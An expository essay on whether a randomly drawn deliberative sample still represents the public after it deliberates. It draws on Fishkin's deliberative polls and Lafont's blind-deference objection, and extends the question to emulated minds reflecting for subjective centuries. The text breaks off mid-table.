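# Whether deliberation over subjective centuries destroys a sample's representativeness

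## Random samples, emulated minds and subjective centuries

A representative sample is a small group that resembles a larger population closely enough that people can learn about the population by asking the group. Pollsters use such samples to find out what the public thinks. Some political scientists also use them to estimate what the public would think if it knew more. They bring together a random sample of citizens, give them information and time to argue, and record their views again at the end. A randomly selected group that learns about an issue, discusses it and reaches a judgment is called a mini-public.

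Members of mini-publics often change their minds, and this has led to a long dispute. A mini-public resembles the public when it first meets, but it is less clear whom its members speak for once they have learned things the public does not know and adopted opinions the public does not hold.

Real mini-publics meet for days, or months at most. In a thought experiment that extends the same dispute, engineers copy people's brains into computers and run the copies so fast that they reflect on humanity's values for centuries of their own time while only a few months pass outside. Understanding what happens to representation in that case requires knowing some statistics, how one kind of mini-public works, and what such a copy would be.

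### Why a random sample can stand for a population

Suppose that 60 percent of a country's adults favour some measure. If we draw one adult at random, there is a 60 percent chance of getting a supporter. If we draw 500, close to 60 percent of them will probably be supporters, because chance differences between individual draws largely cancel out. This happens for every trait at once, including traits that nobody thought to measure, such as stubbornness or distrust of experts. A group chosen to fill quotas for age and sex, by contrast, is sure to match the population only in age and sex.

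Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, insist on random selection for reasons of this kind. It gives everyone an equal probability of selection, and over infinitely many repeated draws the samples average out to the population exactly. It also allows a statistician to state how far off a single sample is likely to be. For a yes-or-no question, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about

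1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share answering yes and n is the number of people in the sample. With p at one half, a sample of 500 has a margin of about 4.4 percentage points, and a sample of 200 has a margin of about 7. The size of the population does not appear in the formula. As long as the population is much larger than the sample, 500 people can stand for the whole world about as accurately as for one city.

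Fishkin and Luskin define political equality as equal counting, meaning that everyone has the same chance of being the decisive voter. Choosing voters by lot also preserves that equality, even if very few people end up voting. In ancient Athens, bodies of several hundred citizens chosen by lot made many of the city's key decisions.

Real samples fall somewhat short of the theory because people can refuse to take part. Fishkin and Luskin, who developed the method and so have a stake in it, report that those who attend their events are a little older, better educated and more interested in the topic than those who stay away, but that few of the differences are significant and most are modest. More fundamentally, the formula covers only the error that comes from drawing some people rather than others, and has no term for anything that happens to those people afterwards.

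### A deliberative poll, step by step

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers have since run more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. He complained that ordinary polls record opinions people have hardly thought about, because the typical respondent first hears the question from the interviewer and answers on the spot.

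A deliberative poll starts like an ordinary poll, with organisers interviewing a random sample about the issue. They invite the respondents to a weekend of discussion only after these interviews, so the baseline answers come from people who have not yet prepared for the discussion. People who decline the invitation have already given their views, so the organisers can also check how this group differs from the people who attend.

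Those who accept receive briefing material that gives the main arguments for and against the proposals. An advisory board, typically made up of people with a stake in the issue, checks it for balance and accuracy, and the organisers publish it. Over the next several weeks, participants tend to follow the news more closely and discuss the subject at home. Fishkin and Luskin count these weeks as part of the treatment but consider them the weaker part, because people at home mostly consult sources and friends they already agree with.

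At the weekend the organisers assign participants at random to small groups, so that people who would seldom meet talk to each other. A trained moderator in each group encourages shy participants to speak, restrains talkative ones and makes sure the group discusses every major argument in the briefing. The groups also prepare questions for panels of experts and policy-makers, and ask them in sessions of the whole assembly. Most of these questions are about what a policy would cost or sacrifice and have no settled factual answer, so the organisers need panellists who disagree with one another. Discussion and questioning alternate until the end of the weekend, when the participants answer the original questionnaire again.

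Many deliberative polls add a control group, a separate random sample whose members answer the questions without deliberating. If a scandal breaks during the weekend and shifts everybody's opinion, the control group's answers will shift too, so researchers can separate the scandal's effect from that of the discussions. Deliberative polls have typically drawn between about 200 people and 466, the number who attended the National Issues Convention in the United States in 1996.

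The distributions of answers before and after deliberation often differ by ten percentage points or more on a question. Stanford University takes the changes to "represent the conclusions the public would reach" if people had more opportunity to inform themselves. That is a strong claim, and a different kind of claim from saying that the sample was well drawn. Input representativeness is how well the group's views match the population's before deliberation, and organisers can measure it against the first round of interviews and other surveys. Output representativeness is how well the group's final judgment matches what the population would conclude after the same process. Nobody can check this directly, because the population never goes through that process.

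### Emulations and subjective time

An emulation here is a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Its original is the living person engineers copied. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation produces the same outputs as its target by any means, while an emulation produces them by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

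Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. This difference is decisive for deliberation, because the purpose of deliberating is to discover how people respond to arguments they have not met before, and a record of past opinions, however cleverly extended, does not contain those responses.

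An emulation can meet the definition and still be a poor one, because Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by how closely the model's predictions match the biological brain. They also grade models by how long the models can keep learning, but the top grade is "years", so the scale does not extend to centuries.

Researchers are a long way from emulating a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the organ, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and a model with 86 billion simplified neurons and wiring estimated from brain scans ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Nobody has uploaded even a fruit fly, as Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* after videos of virtual flies playing computer games went viral. *Building Brains on a Computer*, written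 for Asimov Press by a co-author of the 2025 report, nonetheless predicts that a human brain will run on a computer "likely in the next few decades".

If an emulation did run, its speed would depend on the hardware. A neuron takes a more or less fixed time to do its work, but a computer can step through a model of the neuron slowly or quickly, and the sequence of steps is the same either way. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that subjective time, meaning time as the emulation experiences it, is proportional to the speed of computation:

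subjective time = wall-clock time × speed.

Wall-clock time is time in the outside world, and a speed of 1 is the pace of a living brain. At a speed of 1,000, one day outside contains 1,000 subjective days, or about two years and nine months. The emulation would notice nothing odd in its own thinking if its virtual surroundings and companions ran at the same rate, but the outside world would seem nearly frozen. If it asked its original a question and the reply took ten minutes, the emulation would wait a subjective week.

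Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions tentatively. They also hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious, which some philosophers reject. Much of what follows assumes only that an emulation can reason, learn and form judgments as its original would.

### The long reflection

The idea that humanity might need centuries of thought comes from the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity should first bring the risk of its own destruction under control, then take its time to work out what kind of future is worth having, and only then act on the answer. He calls the middle stage the long reflection. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which describes it as lasting "perhaps tens of thousands of years" and gives spreading to the stars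 as an example of the irreversible decisions that should wait for it. In an interview Stocker also quotes, MacAskill pictured perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he thought a very short delay for a civilisation that might last billions of years.

The motive for the long reflection is humanity's record of moral error. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. If someone like him could be so wrong, people today are probably wrong about something comparable, and a mistake carried to other star systems might be impossible to undo. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues that settlers leaving a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery across the galaxy, and settlers leaving sixty years ago would have taken segregation. It also notes that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact blueprint. Critics such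 as Stocker doubt that humanity could sustain such a pause or that it would end in agreement.

Part of the trouble with the plan is that a 10,000-year pause gives impatient groups a long time in which to break it, and a group that expects others to break it has a reason to go first. Fast computation would fit the same amount of thinking into less time. Stocker, although sceptical of the whole idea, works through the arithmetic. On one estimate, all the humans who have ever lived have performed a total of about 10³⁶ mental computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second. If the reflection required only more computation, a machine on that scale might finish in days. *For A Deep Reflection* predicts a less extreme version, in which AI-assisted reflection accomplishes more in a few years than unaided humans would in a thousand.

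Both essays refer to artificial intelligence. Emulations would save time in the same way, and they would start with the values of actual people, which an AI system might lack. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that some supporters of the research hope machines built on the brain's architecture would be easier to align with human values. The Asimov Press essay's author started with a similar hope but has become less certain of it.

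Emulation also brings back the problem of sampling. MacAskill's 10 billion people would need no representatives, because all of them would take part. But emulating 10 billion brains is a far larger task than emulating a few hundred, so anyone who tried to do the reflection with emulations would be tempted to start with a sample.

### Five hundred copies, three hundred years

The example used from here on is invented, including its numbers. Organisers draw 500 people at random from the world's adults, and all of them agree to take part. Engineers make one faithful emulation of each person. The 500 copies then deliberate together for 300 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed, which takes about 110 days in the outside world. During those 110 days, the originals go on with their lives.

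Some of these stipulations are generous. Researchers map a brain's wiring at the level of synapses only after death, by fixing the tissue and usually cutting it into very thin slices, so a living original is an extra assumption beyond the emulation itself. The emulation would also have to run much faster than the 86-billion-neuron model, at whose pace 300 subjective years would take between 19,500 and 36,000 years. No human mind has lasted three centuries, so we also have to assume that one could stay sane and able to learn for that long.

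The copies deliberate for about 55,000 times as long as participants in a two-day deliberative poll. Together they put in 150,000 person-years of thought, far more than any real mini-public but a tiny fraction of the 100 trillion person-years that MacAskill imagined.

On the first day, the copies represent the world's adults as well as the originals do, to within the same 4.4 points, because each copy would fill in a questionnaire as its original would. By day 110 it is less clear whom they represent, since the copies have had three centuries of argument and company while the originals have had a season of ordinary life. In a real deliberative poll, the same person answers questionnaires before and after deliberating, then goes home and lives with the change. Here the person who gave the first answers is still around, probably still holds most of them, and can read the copy's conclusions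 and reject them. The originals therefore form a control group matched person for person, which no real poll has ever had, but they are also the people the copies set out to speak for.

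## How far opinions move in a few days of deliberation

In 2011 the Japanese government was considering privatising the national pension system. Current workers paid for current pensioners, and because Japan was ageing, there were fewer and fewer workers to support each pensioner. Under the proposed funded system, each worker would invest for their own retirement, so this ratio would no longer matter. Ordinary polls found that close to 70 percent of the public liked the idea.

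Organisers of a deliberative poll then put the question to a random sample. Before deliberating, 69 percent supported the funded system, but after a long weekend of discussion 29 percent did. They had realised that people who invest their own pensions also bear the risk of losing money. More of them favoured a higher consumption tax if the money went into the existing system, and the government later followed the same logic.

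The sample agreed almost exactly with the public at the start of the weekend and was about 40 points away by the end. We cannot tell from the totals alone how many individuals changed their minds or how long they kept their new opinions.

### Net change and gross change

Net change is the change in a group's total or average. Gross change is the share of individuals who gave a different answer, whichever way they moved. In the Japanese poll, the net change was a 40-point drop in support, so the gross change was at least 40 percent. It could have been as high as 98 percent, if every initial supporter had dropped their support and nearly everyone else had become a supporter.

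In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell measured both kinds of change at the first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in April 1994. They interviewed 869 people from across Britain about crime, then brought 301 of them together for a weekend. On the Saturday and Sunday, the participants spent about ten and a half hours in small groups and question sessions.

On 35 of the 52 questions about policy and its factual premises, the average answer changed by more than chance would explain. Most of the questions used a five-point scale. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for letting courts take account of a suspect's silence fell from 3.39 to 2.96. Even a one-point shift in an average would be extraordinary, because many people's answers change little and movements in opposite directions cancel out. At the end of the weekend, participants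 still wanted tough sentences, but less tough than they had wanted before.

Average support for the death penalty barely changed, from 3.80 to 3.79, but 42 percent of participants gave a different answer the second time, and 8 percent switched sides. The average on ending the presumption of innocence also stayed almost the same, though 55 percent changed their answers and 18 percent switched sides. Participants switched sides most often on whether only dangerous criminals should go to prison, where 29 percent did so.

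The Manchester poll had no control group, so we do not know how many of these people would have changed their answers without deliberating. People without a firm opinion often answer inconsistently when asked the same question again. In an analysis that Luskin and colleagues cite, the political scientist Philip Converse found that answers given two years apart looked as if a small group held steady views and everyone else answered at random. Such wavering inflates gross change but mostly cancels out in the average, so the net changes are better evidence that deliberation had an effect. The gross figures probably overstate that effect.

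Participants also became better informed. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent, and the share who knew that it had more prisoners serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 percent. In four of the five policy areas that Luskin and colleagues analysed, the participants who were best informed at the end had moved further in the group's direction than the worst informed, by roughly 7 to 10 percent of the scale. That fits the idea that learning changed their minds, but people who learn a lot in a weekend may also be readier to change their minds for other reasons.

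### America in One Room

A larger experiment in the United States, America in One Room, did have a control group. It brought registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). Of the 526 who came, 523 completed the final questionnaire. The control group was 844 people who did not take part but answered essentially the same questions at about the same times.

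The participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The parties were sharply divided on 26 of them beforehand. On each of these, at least 15 percent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans the other, and in each party most of the other members with an opinion leaned the same way. The largest and smallest changes in each party's average on these 26 proposals were as follows.

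| Party | Proposal | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | 7.9 | 5.3 | −2.6 |
| Republicans | Tax capital gains at the same rate as wages | 4.61 | 4.58 | −0.03 |
| Democrats | Give every newborn a government-funded bond, usable from age 18 | 6.8 | 3.5 | −3.3 |
| Democrats | Repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law | 1.87 | 1.84 | −0.03 |

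Republican support for first sending undocumented immigrants home fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for the bonds fell from 62% to 21%. These falls are as large as the one in Japan, although each is within one party, not the whole sample. The control group hardly changed.

The average positions of Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 of them the convergence was statistically significant after comparison with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues count one proposal on which the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. Among the 21 less divisive proposals, the parties moved significantly closer on only five.

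But deliberation sometimes made a group's views less moderate. Support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23 to 62 percent among Republicans and from 66 to 88 percent among Democrats, most of whom had already been in favour.

The participants who began at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. Republicans who had rated admitting fewer refugees at 10, for example, averaged 6.49 afterwards. Much of this could happen without any deliberation, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down, and some people who choose an extreme rating will choose a milder one when asked again. But the same would happen in the control group, and the parties' strongest partisans converged significantly more in Dallas than in the control group on all 26 proposals.

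Participants had only about 20 minutes per proposal, as each of the five topics got a 90-minute small-group session and a 90-minute session with experts. Several of the biggest changes came when participants met an objection they had apparently not considered. For example, Democrats worried about what new programmes would cost when the national debt was already high, and about setting a single minimum wage for places with very different living costs. Opinions that one or two good objections could overturn were probably not very firm.

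### Which part of the weekend changes people's minds

A control group can show that a deliberative poll changes opinions, but not how much of the change comes from the briefing, the talk at home or the discussions at the event. Fishkin and colleagues report that when researchers have tested these parts separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that discussion causes most of the change.

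Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, tested the effect of the formal discussions directly by changing the order of topics. In March 2002, 132 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and its surrounding towns spent a weekend discussing whether the local airport should expand, maintain or end its commercial flights, and whether towns should share some of the property tax from new businesses or keep it all.

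Everyone received the same briefing and had the same weeks to talk about both topics at home. On Saturday morning, a randomly chosen half of the small groups discussed the airport, while the other half discussed tax sharing. Everyone then answered the questionnaire again before the groups swapped topics. At that point the two halves differed systematically only in what they had discussed that morning, so each could serve as a control group for the other.

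The researchers scored opinions on tax sharing from −1 to 1, with positive scores for people who preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to purely local control. The half that had just discussed tax sharing moved from −0.153 to 0.160. The half that had discussed the airport barely moved, from −0.074 to −0.086, even though its members had been free to read and talk about tax sharing for weeks. After they discussed tax sharing too, they moved to 0.232. On this topic, the formal discussions caused most of the change.

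Opinion on the airport moved less. By the end of the first session, the half that had discussed the airport had shifted away from expansion by 0.168 on a similar scale, and the half that had not discussed it had shifted by 0.085. The difference was small enough to be chance, and neither half moved much after that, so most of the change had apparently come during the weeks at home. Fishkin and Luskin's view that those weeks are the weaker part of the treatment therefore held for the other topic but not for the airport.

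Farrar and colleagues think opinions moved less on the airport because people already knew more about it. In the preceding year, the area's most widely read newspaper had published 74 articles on airport expansion and had mentioned tax sharing only seven times. Before the event, participants correctly answered 39 percent of factual questions about the airport and 25 percent of those about tax sharing. People who have already heard most of the arguments on a topic have less reason to change their minds when they hear them again.

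Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because few topics in American politics were more familiar in 2019 than immigration, and Republicans in Dallas changed more on immigration than on almost anything else. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that partisans had formed their views after hearing only one side. If so, how much a person's opinion moves depends on how many of the opposing arguments they have already seriously considered, and a topic can be in the news for years without people considering any.

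The random assignment in New Haven supports a causal conclusion, but the participants did not resemble the local public very closely. Only about one in eight of the people interviewed came to the weekend, and a third of attendees had been to graduate school, compared with an eighth of the voting population. The same discussions might have changed a more typical group's opinions by a different amount.

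### Agreeing on what the options are

The New Haven participants also changed in a way that averages cannot show. Suppose one third of a group ranks three options in the order X, Y, Z, another third ranks them Y, Z, X, and the last third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Whichever option wins a vote, a majority would prefer another, so the group has no clear first choice.

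This cannot happen if the group's preferences are single-peaked. That means someone can arrange the options in a line, such as from least to most sharing, so that every member has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it on either side. Members may disagree completely about which option is best, so long as they all see the options as lying along the same line. Real groups almost never meet this condition exactly, so the researchers measured how close a group came with

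S = m/n,

where n is the number of people in the group and m is the size of the largest subgroup whose preferences are single-peaked.

For tax sharing, S rose from 0.52 before the event to 0.80 at the end. In the half that discussed tax sharing first, the whole increase came by the end of that session. In the other half, about a quarter of the increase came before its members discussed the topic and the rest afterwards. For the airport, S rose from 0.77 to 0.81. The tax-sharing option that could beat every other in a head-to-head vote also changed, from sharing encouraged by the state to sharing by voluntary agreement.

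This matters for representation because a deliberating group can report what the public would conclude only if the group reaches a conclusion. On an unfamiliar subject, the public's preferences may be too disordered to produce a clear majority view. In that case, part of what deliberation adds is an order that the public's preferences lack, which makes the sample's final judgment more usable but less like the opinion it began with.

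### What happens after people go home

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed up with the America in One Room participants and the control group in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024). In July 2020, about ten months after the weekend, 491 of the participants answered the policy questions again. The researchers combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

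| Topic | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The overall score moved by only 0.27 during the weekend because participants became more conservative on the economy and more liberal on everything else. A combined score can therefore hide large changes on single topics, just as a group average can hide changes in individuals. Ten months later, about 70 percent of the movement on immigration had disappeared, as had more than 80 percent of the movement on foreign policy and the economy. The control group's opinions also moved over those ten months, and once Fishkin and colleagues allowed for this, the lasting effects on policy opinions seemed to vanish,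 even on health care, which had looked like an exception. In PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a summary for general readers, the team said participants had "for the most part reverted" in their policy views and in their feelings about the other party.

Other effects did last. Participants were more likely than the control group to follow the 2020 election campaign and to think their own political opinions worth hearing. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, although they had not known this any better at the end of the weekend. Just before the election, 59.5 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 percent of the control group.

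Some of the voting gap may have existed from the start, because the control group was slightly more conservative and less educated than the participants. To allow for this, the researchers used the control group to build a model that predicted people's votes from their characteristics and pre-event opinions. The model was accurate for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those near the middle of the policy scale. The researchers attribute the extra support to a "civic awakening" that made people more engaged in politics. If they are right, a weekend of deliberation can change how people behave a year later, even after most of the opinion changes it produced have disappeared.

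Changes in opinion lasted better after a later event in the same series, on voting and elections. Organisers held it online in 2023 with about 580 registered voters, according to *America in One Room* by NORC, the survey organisation that drew the samples. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study reports that support for giving people with felony convictions the vote when they leave prison rose from 50 to 65 percent and was 58 percent three months later. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at polling places rose from 49 to 72 percent, then fell to 59. Support for auditing a random sample of ballots rose from 57 to 64 percent and stayed there. All these changes remained significant compared with a control group.

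With only these two follow-ups, we cannot tell why more survived this time. The second survey came after three months rather than ten, the topic was different, and the first group had gone home to a bitter presidential campaign.

The fading shows that some of the change depended on the setting. Participants had balanced information, a moderator, and companions who disagreed with them at the event, then went home to their usual news and friends and forgot some of what they had heard. Fishkin and colleagues regard this as unimportant for public consultation, because a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Participants may have judged the arguments well even if they later forgot the details.

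That defence is reasonable, but it complicates the claim to represent the public. If the whole population deliberated for a weekend, most people would probably drift back towards their earlier opinions afterwards too. "What the public would conclude" could then mean its opinion at the end of the weekend, which is all a deliberative poll is designed to estimate, or its opinion the following summer. The two might be nearly as far apart as the opinions before and after deliberation.

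The emulations in the invented example would spend 300 subjective years in a world organised around deliberation, while their originals carried on with ordinary life. Returning to ordinary life undid much of the change in opinions in Dallas, but the emulations would never return to it. We therefore cannot use the rate of fading in these studies to predict that they would drift back towards the opinions they started with.

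### Why a weekend is a poor guide to centuries

The people in these studies mostly judged policies, such as how long prison sentences should be or who should pay for pensions. Recent uses of the method are similar. In October 2025, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The organisers compared both groups with control groups, though even a perfectly random group of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 points. Stanford FSI's *NextGen Roundtable* describes a 2026 event, with the same lab as a partner, where participants deliberated on national policy questions before the midterm elections.

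A person can change their mind about a policy without changing any deeper value. Someone who wants a secure old age may support private pensions on Friday and oppose them on Sunday, while still wanting that security. Farrar and colleagues name two ways that deliberation may work. People may connect their policy opinions more accurately to the values they already have, as in this example, or they may give their values new weights, such as by caring more about the general good. Either process could have produced the changes in New Haven.

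One possible test is whether people's opinions become easier or harder to predict from facts such as income and home ownership. They should become easier to predict if people were only connecting policies to their existing interests, and harder if people were giving more weight to the general good. The New Haven results are inconclusive on this question.

In Manchester, Luskin and colleagues asked about the values behind people's opinions only before the event, because they expected little change. Their policy results give some indirect support for that expectation. Fewer participants changed their views on questions that touched on family and morality than on most others. Only 7 percent changed sides, even partly, on whether teaching children right from wrong would reduce crime, but nearly everyone had agreed at the outset that it would, so there was little room for change.

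The 2023 event came closer to measuring a value directly. Support for making sure that everyone who wants to vote can do so rose from 75 to 92 percent, then fell to 85 percent three months later. However, most people already accepted this goal, and the change was towards stronger agreement. The copies would have to decide what humanity should ultimately aim for, and nobody in these experiments faced that question.

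A more serious obstacle is that polling people once before a weekend and once after it cannot show how their opinions would change over a much longer time. Opinions might level off once people have heard every argument, keep moving as they think of new ones, or swing back and forth for generations. In citizens' assemblies, a sample can meet over many weekends for months, but the members try to agree on a recommendation, so the results do not show how each member's private opinion would have developed.

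The three measurements in New Haven weakly suggest that opinions move less as deliberation continues. The half that began with tax sharing moved by 0.313 by the end of its first session on the subject and by only 0.090 over the rest of the weekend, perhaps because it had already heard the most persuasive arguments. But those participants had only one briefing booklet and a few experts to draw on, while the copies would have three centuries to invent their own arguments. Farrar and colleagues expect that longer deliberation would "do still more", but their experiment lasted less than two days.

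## The objection that a changed sample no longer mirrors the public

Participants' opinions at the end of a deliberative poll often contradict the public's, but organisers still pass them on to governments as advice.

Officials planning changes to hospitals in Leicester, England, faced a version of this problem. A citizens' jury, a small mini-public, recommended one plan, but 150,000 people signed a petition demanding another. The jurors had studied the question, but voters had not chosen them and could not remove them.

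### What a group can represent

Suppose 60 percent of a town's adults want to sell the town's water company, but only 40 percent would want to if every adult spent a weekend hearing the arguments. There may also be a correct answer, meaning that one decision would serve the town better whatever anyone thinks.

A group of townspeople could represent the town's present opinion, the opinion it would reach, or the correct answer. A sample has input representativeness if about 60 percent of its members favour the sale when they arrive, and output representativeness if about 40 percent favour it when they leave. If 60 percent still favoured the sale on Sunday evening, the sample would match the town's present opinion but would be a poor guide to what the town would conclude. A large change therefore shows that a sample no longer represents the town's present opinion, but the sample may still represent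 the opinion the town would reach.

Neither kind of representativeness guarantees a correct answer, because the whole town could deliberate and still decide badly. Mini-publics in different countries, or in one country a generation apart, can reach opposite conclusions on the same question, and they cannot all be right. Three good water engineers, by contrast, might find the best decision without representing anyone.

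### Mirror, filter and blind deference

Defenders of mini-publics usually make two claims. The mirror claim is that participants resemble the public and so can stand for it. The filter claim is that deliberation makes their opinions better considered. A mini-public seems to offer both advantages, whereas an ordinary poll offers only the first and an expert committee only the second.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that this combination is an illusion. She objects to the proposal to let mini-publics make binding decisions.

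1. People govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they live under as their own. They may leave decisions to others, as long as they have some reason to expect decisions that fit their values and aims.
2. The filter claim gives people a reason to defer to whoever judges best. It gives them no reason to prefer a random sample of citizens to a panel of experts.
3. The mirror claim gives people a reason to trust participants who resemble them. But a sample that mirrors a divided public contains the same divisions, so it cannot resemble every person outside it.
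4. Deliberation changes participants' opinions, so afterwards the majority of the sample may disagree even with the majority of the public.
5. People outside the sample cannot know whether they would have ended up in its majority or its minority.
6. Anyone outside who accepts the sample's decision therefore defers blindly, and people who defer blindly are not governing themselves.

The objection applies even when the discussions are good and the moderators unbiased, because deliberating well may move a mini-public's members further from everyone else in opinion. Lafont calls it usurpation for them to present their new opinions as the voice of the people, but she does not object to mini-publics that only advise. A minority that can show that a fair sample came to share its view can use that result to challenge a settled majority and give everyone else a reason to reconsider the question.

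Lafont sets out the argument in full in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) answers critics of the book, who attack different parts of the argument.

### Why not choose better judges?

Lafont sees no reason to limit the panel to a random sample of citizens if only the quality of the decision matters. Organisers could add knowledgeable foreigners, or exclude people who are likely to be biased, as courts do when they select juries. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a mirror of the population were the best panel for every question. The filter claim also raises a problem for elections, because if uninformed opinion deserves no special consideration, it is hard to see why uninformed people should vote.

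This is convincing for mainly factual questions. It is less convincing for questions about how much financial risk pensioners should bear or what a water company owes its poorest customers, because the answers depend partly on what people care about. Nobody is an expert on that in the way an engineer is an expert on pipes. A random sample, unlike a panel of engineers, brings the public's values into the discussion in roughly the right proportions.

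A defender of mini-publics can therefore combine the two claims, arguing that the participants began with the public's values and that deliberation improved their judgment of what those values require. The result would then be a better-informed version of what the public already wants. In this argument, the sample has to mirror the public only in its starting values, so the participants' final opinions can differ from the public's.

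Lafont accepts that when a sample shares the public's background values and assumptions, the public could come to find the sample's conclusions reasonable. But she thinks those conclusions have no democratic authority until the public actually accepts them, because knowing that others could persuade us of something is different from being persuaded.

### Whether participants are still like everyone else

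Lafont accepts that participants are like everyone else in a weak sense: they are ordinary citizens, unlikely to have the hidden agendas that people suspect in politicians and lobbyists. But to treat their conclusion as a substitute for our own, we would need them to share our values and aims, and a representative sample includes people with opposing values. Someone who trusts the charity Oxfam on poverty relief cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. People can always read what the majority decided and why, and see whether they agree, but then they are trusting their own judgment rather than the sample's.

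Other defenders of mini-publics reply that participants remain ordinary citizens throughout. Plenty of people change their minds after taking a class or joining a reading group, and nobody thinks they have left the public. Participants live under the policies they choose, return to their jobs afterwards, and know that anyone else could have been drawn in their place. They can also explain their decision in public, which is a form of accountability even if voters cannot punish them. In one French citizens' convention, 65 percent of members said they did not speak only for themselves.

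This reply is right that deliberation doesn't make participants into something like an elite, but their opinions still differ from the public's. A neighbour who has spent a year studying water policy is still a neighbour, but her view of the water company is no longer a good guide to what the rest of the street thinks.

A survey study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, which Lafont discusses, partly supports both sides. Respondents were more likely to accept a citizens' assembly's decision if they saw its members as people like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for whether respondents liked the decision. But they also wanted the assembly to include enough people who shared the trait that mattered for the issue, as well as members of the opposing camp. As Lafont says, a survey can show whom people trust but not whether they should.

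### What the public would think

Fishkin attacks a different part of the argument. He agrees that few people outside a deliberative poll share the opinions its participants reach, but he regards this as the reason for holding one. The result describes what the public would think under good conditions for thinking, so he doesn't consider it a defect that the public thinks something else now. He compares the poll to a jury that votes before and after a trial, where nobody would convict on the basis of the first vote. A government has to act on some opinion, and he sees little reason to prefer an uninformed majority's opinion to an informed one's.

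This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that change alone discredits a sample, but it is less effective against Lafont's view of self-government. Lafont thinks that citizens must be able to regard the reasoning behind their laws as their own. A jury decides one case under a law that authorizes it, and people outside the courtroom do not have to regard its reasoning that way.

She also considers what would follow if Fishkin's claim were true beyond doubt. Suppose that after decades of refinement, deliberative polls reliably predict what a community would conclude if all its members deliberated, and citizens then vote to let the polls decide contested issues. The polls would be fully representative in their output. Citizens could not hold participants to account for a decision, since participants would only be reporting the community's own considered conclusion. In her view, citizens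 would still have lost something, because their laws would follow the reasoning of people they might have become, and over the years they would understand those laws less and less.

The dispute is only partly about accuracy. Even if Fishkin showed that his samples perfectly predict what the public would conclude after deliberating, Lafont would still say that the public has not governed itself until it has deliberated.

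### How blind the deference is

Lafont distinguishes three kinds of blind deference. Deference is reflectively blind if people have no reason for their choice of whom to defer to, and informationally blind if they know nothing about the issue. She objects to the third kind, politically blind deference, where people have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. A voter who picks candidates by tossing a coin is politically blind, but a voter who knows nothing about water policy and follows a party that shares her values is only informationally blind.

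She overstates the case when she says that people outside a mini-public have no more reason to expect agreement with its majority than with its minority. In the water company example, suppose that a sample of 100 townspeople has perfect output representativeness. Over the weekend, 30 of the 60 supporters turn against the sale, and 10 of the 40 opponents come to support it.

| Opinion on arrival | Participants | Opposed at the end | Share opposed at the end |
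|---|---|---|---|
| For the sale | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Against the sale | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

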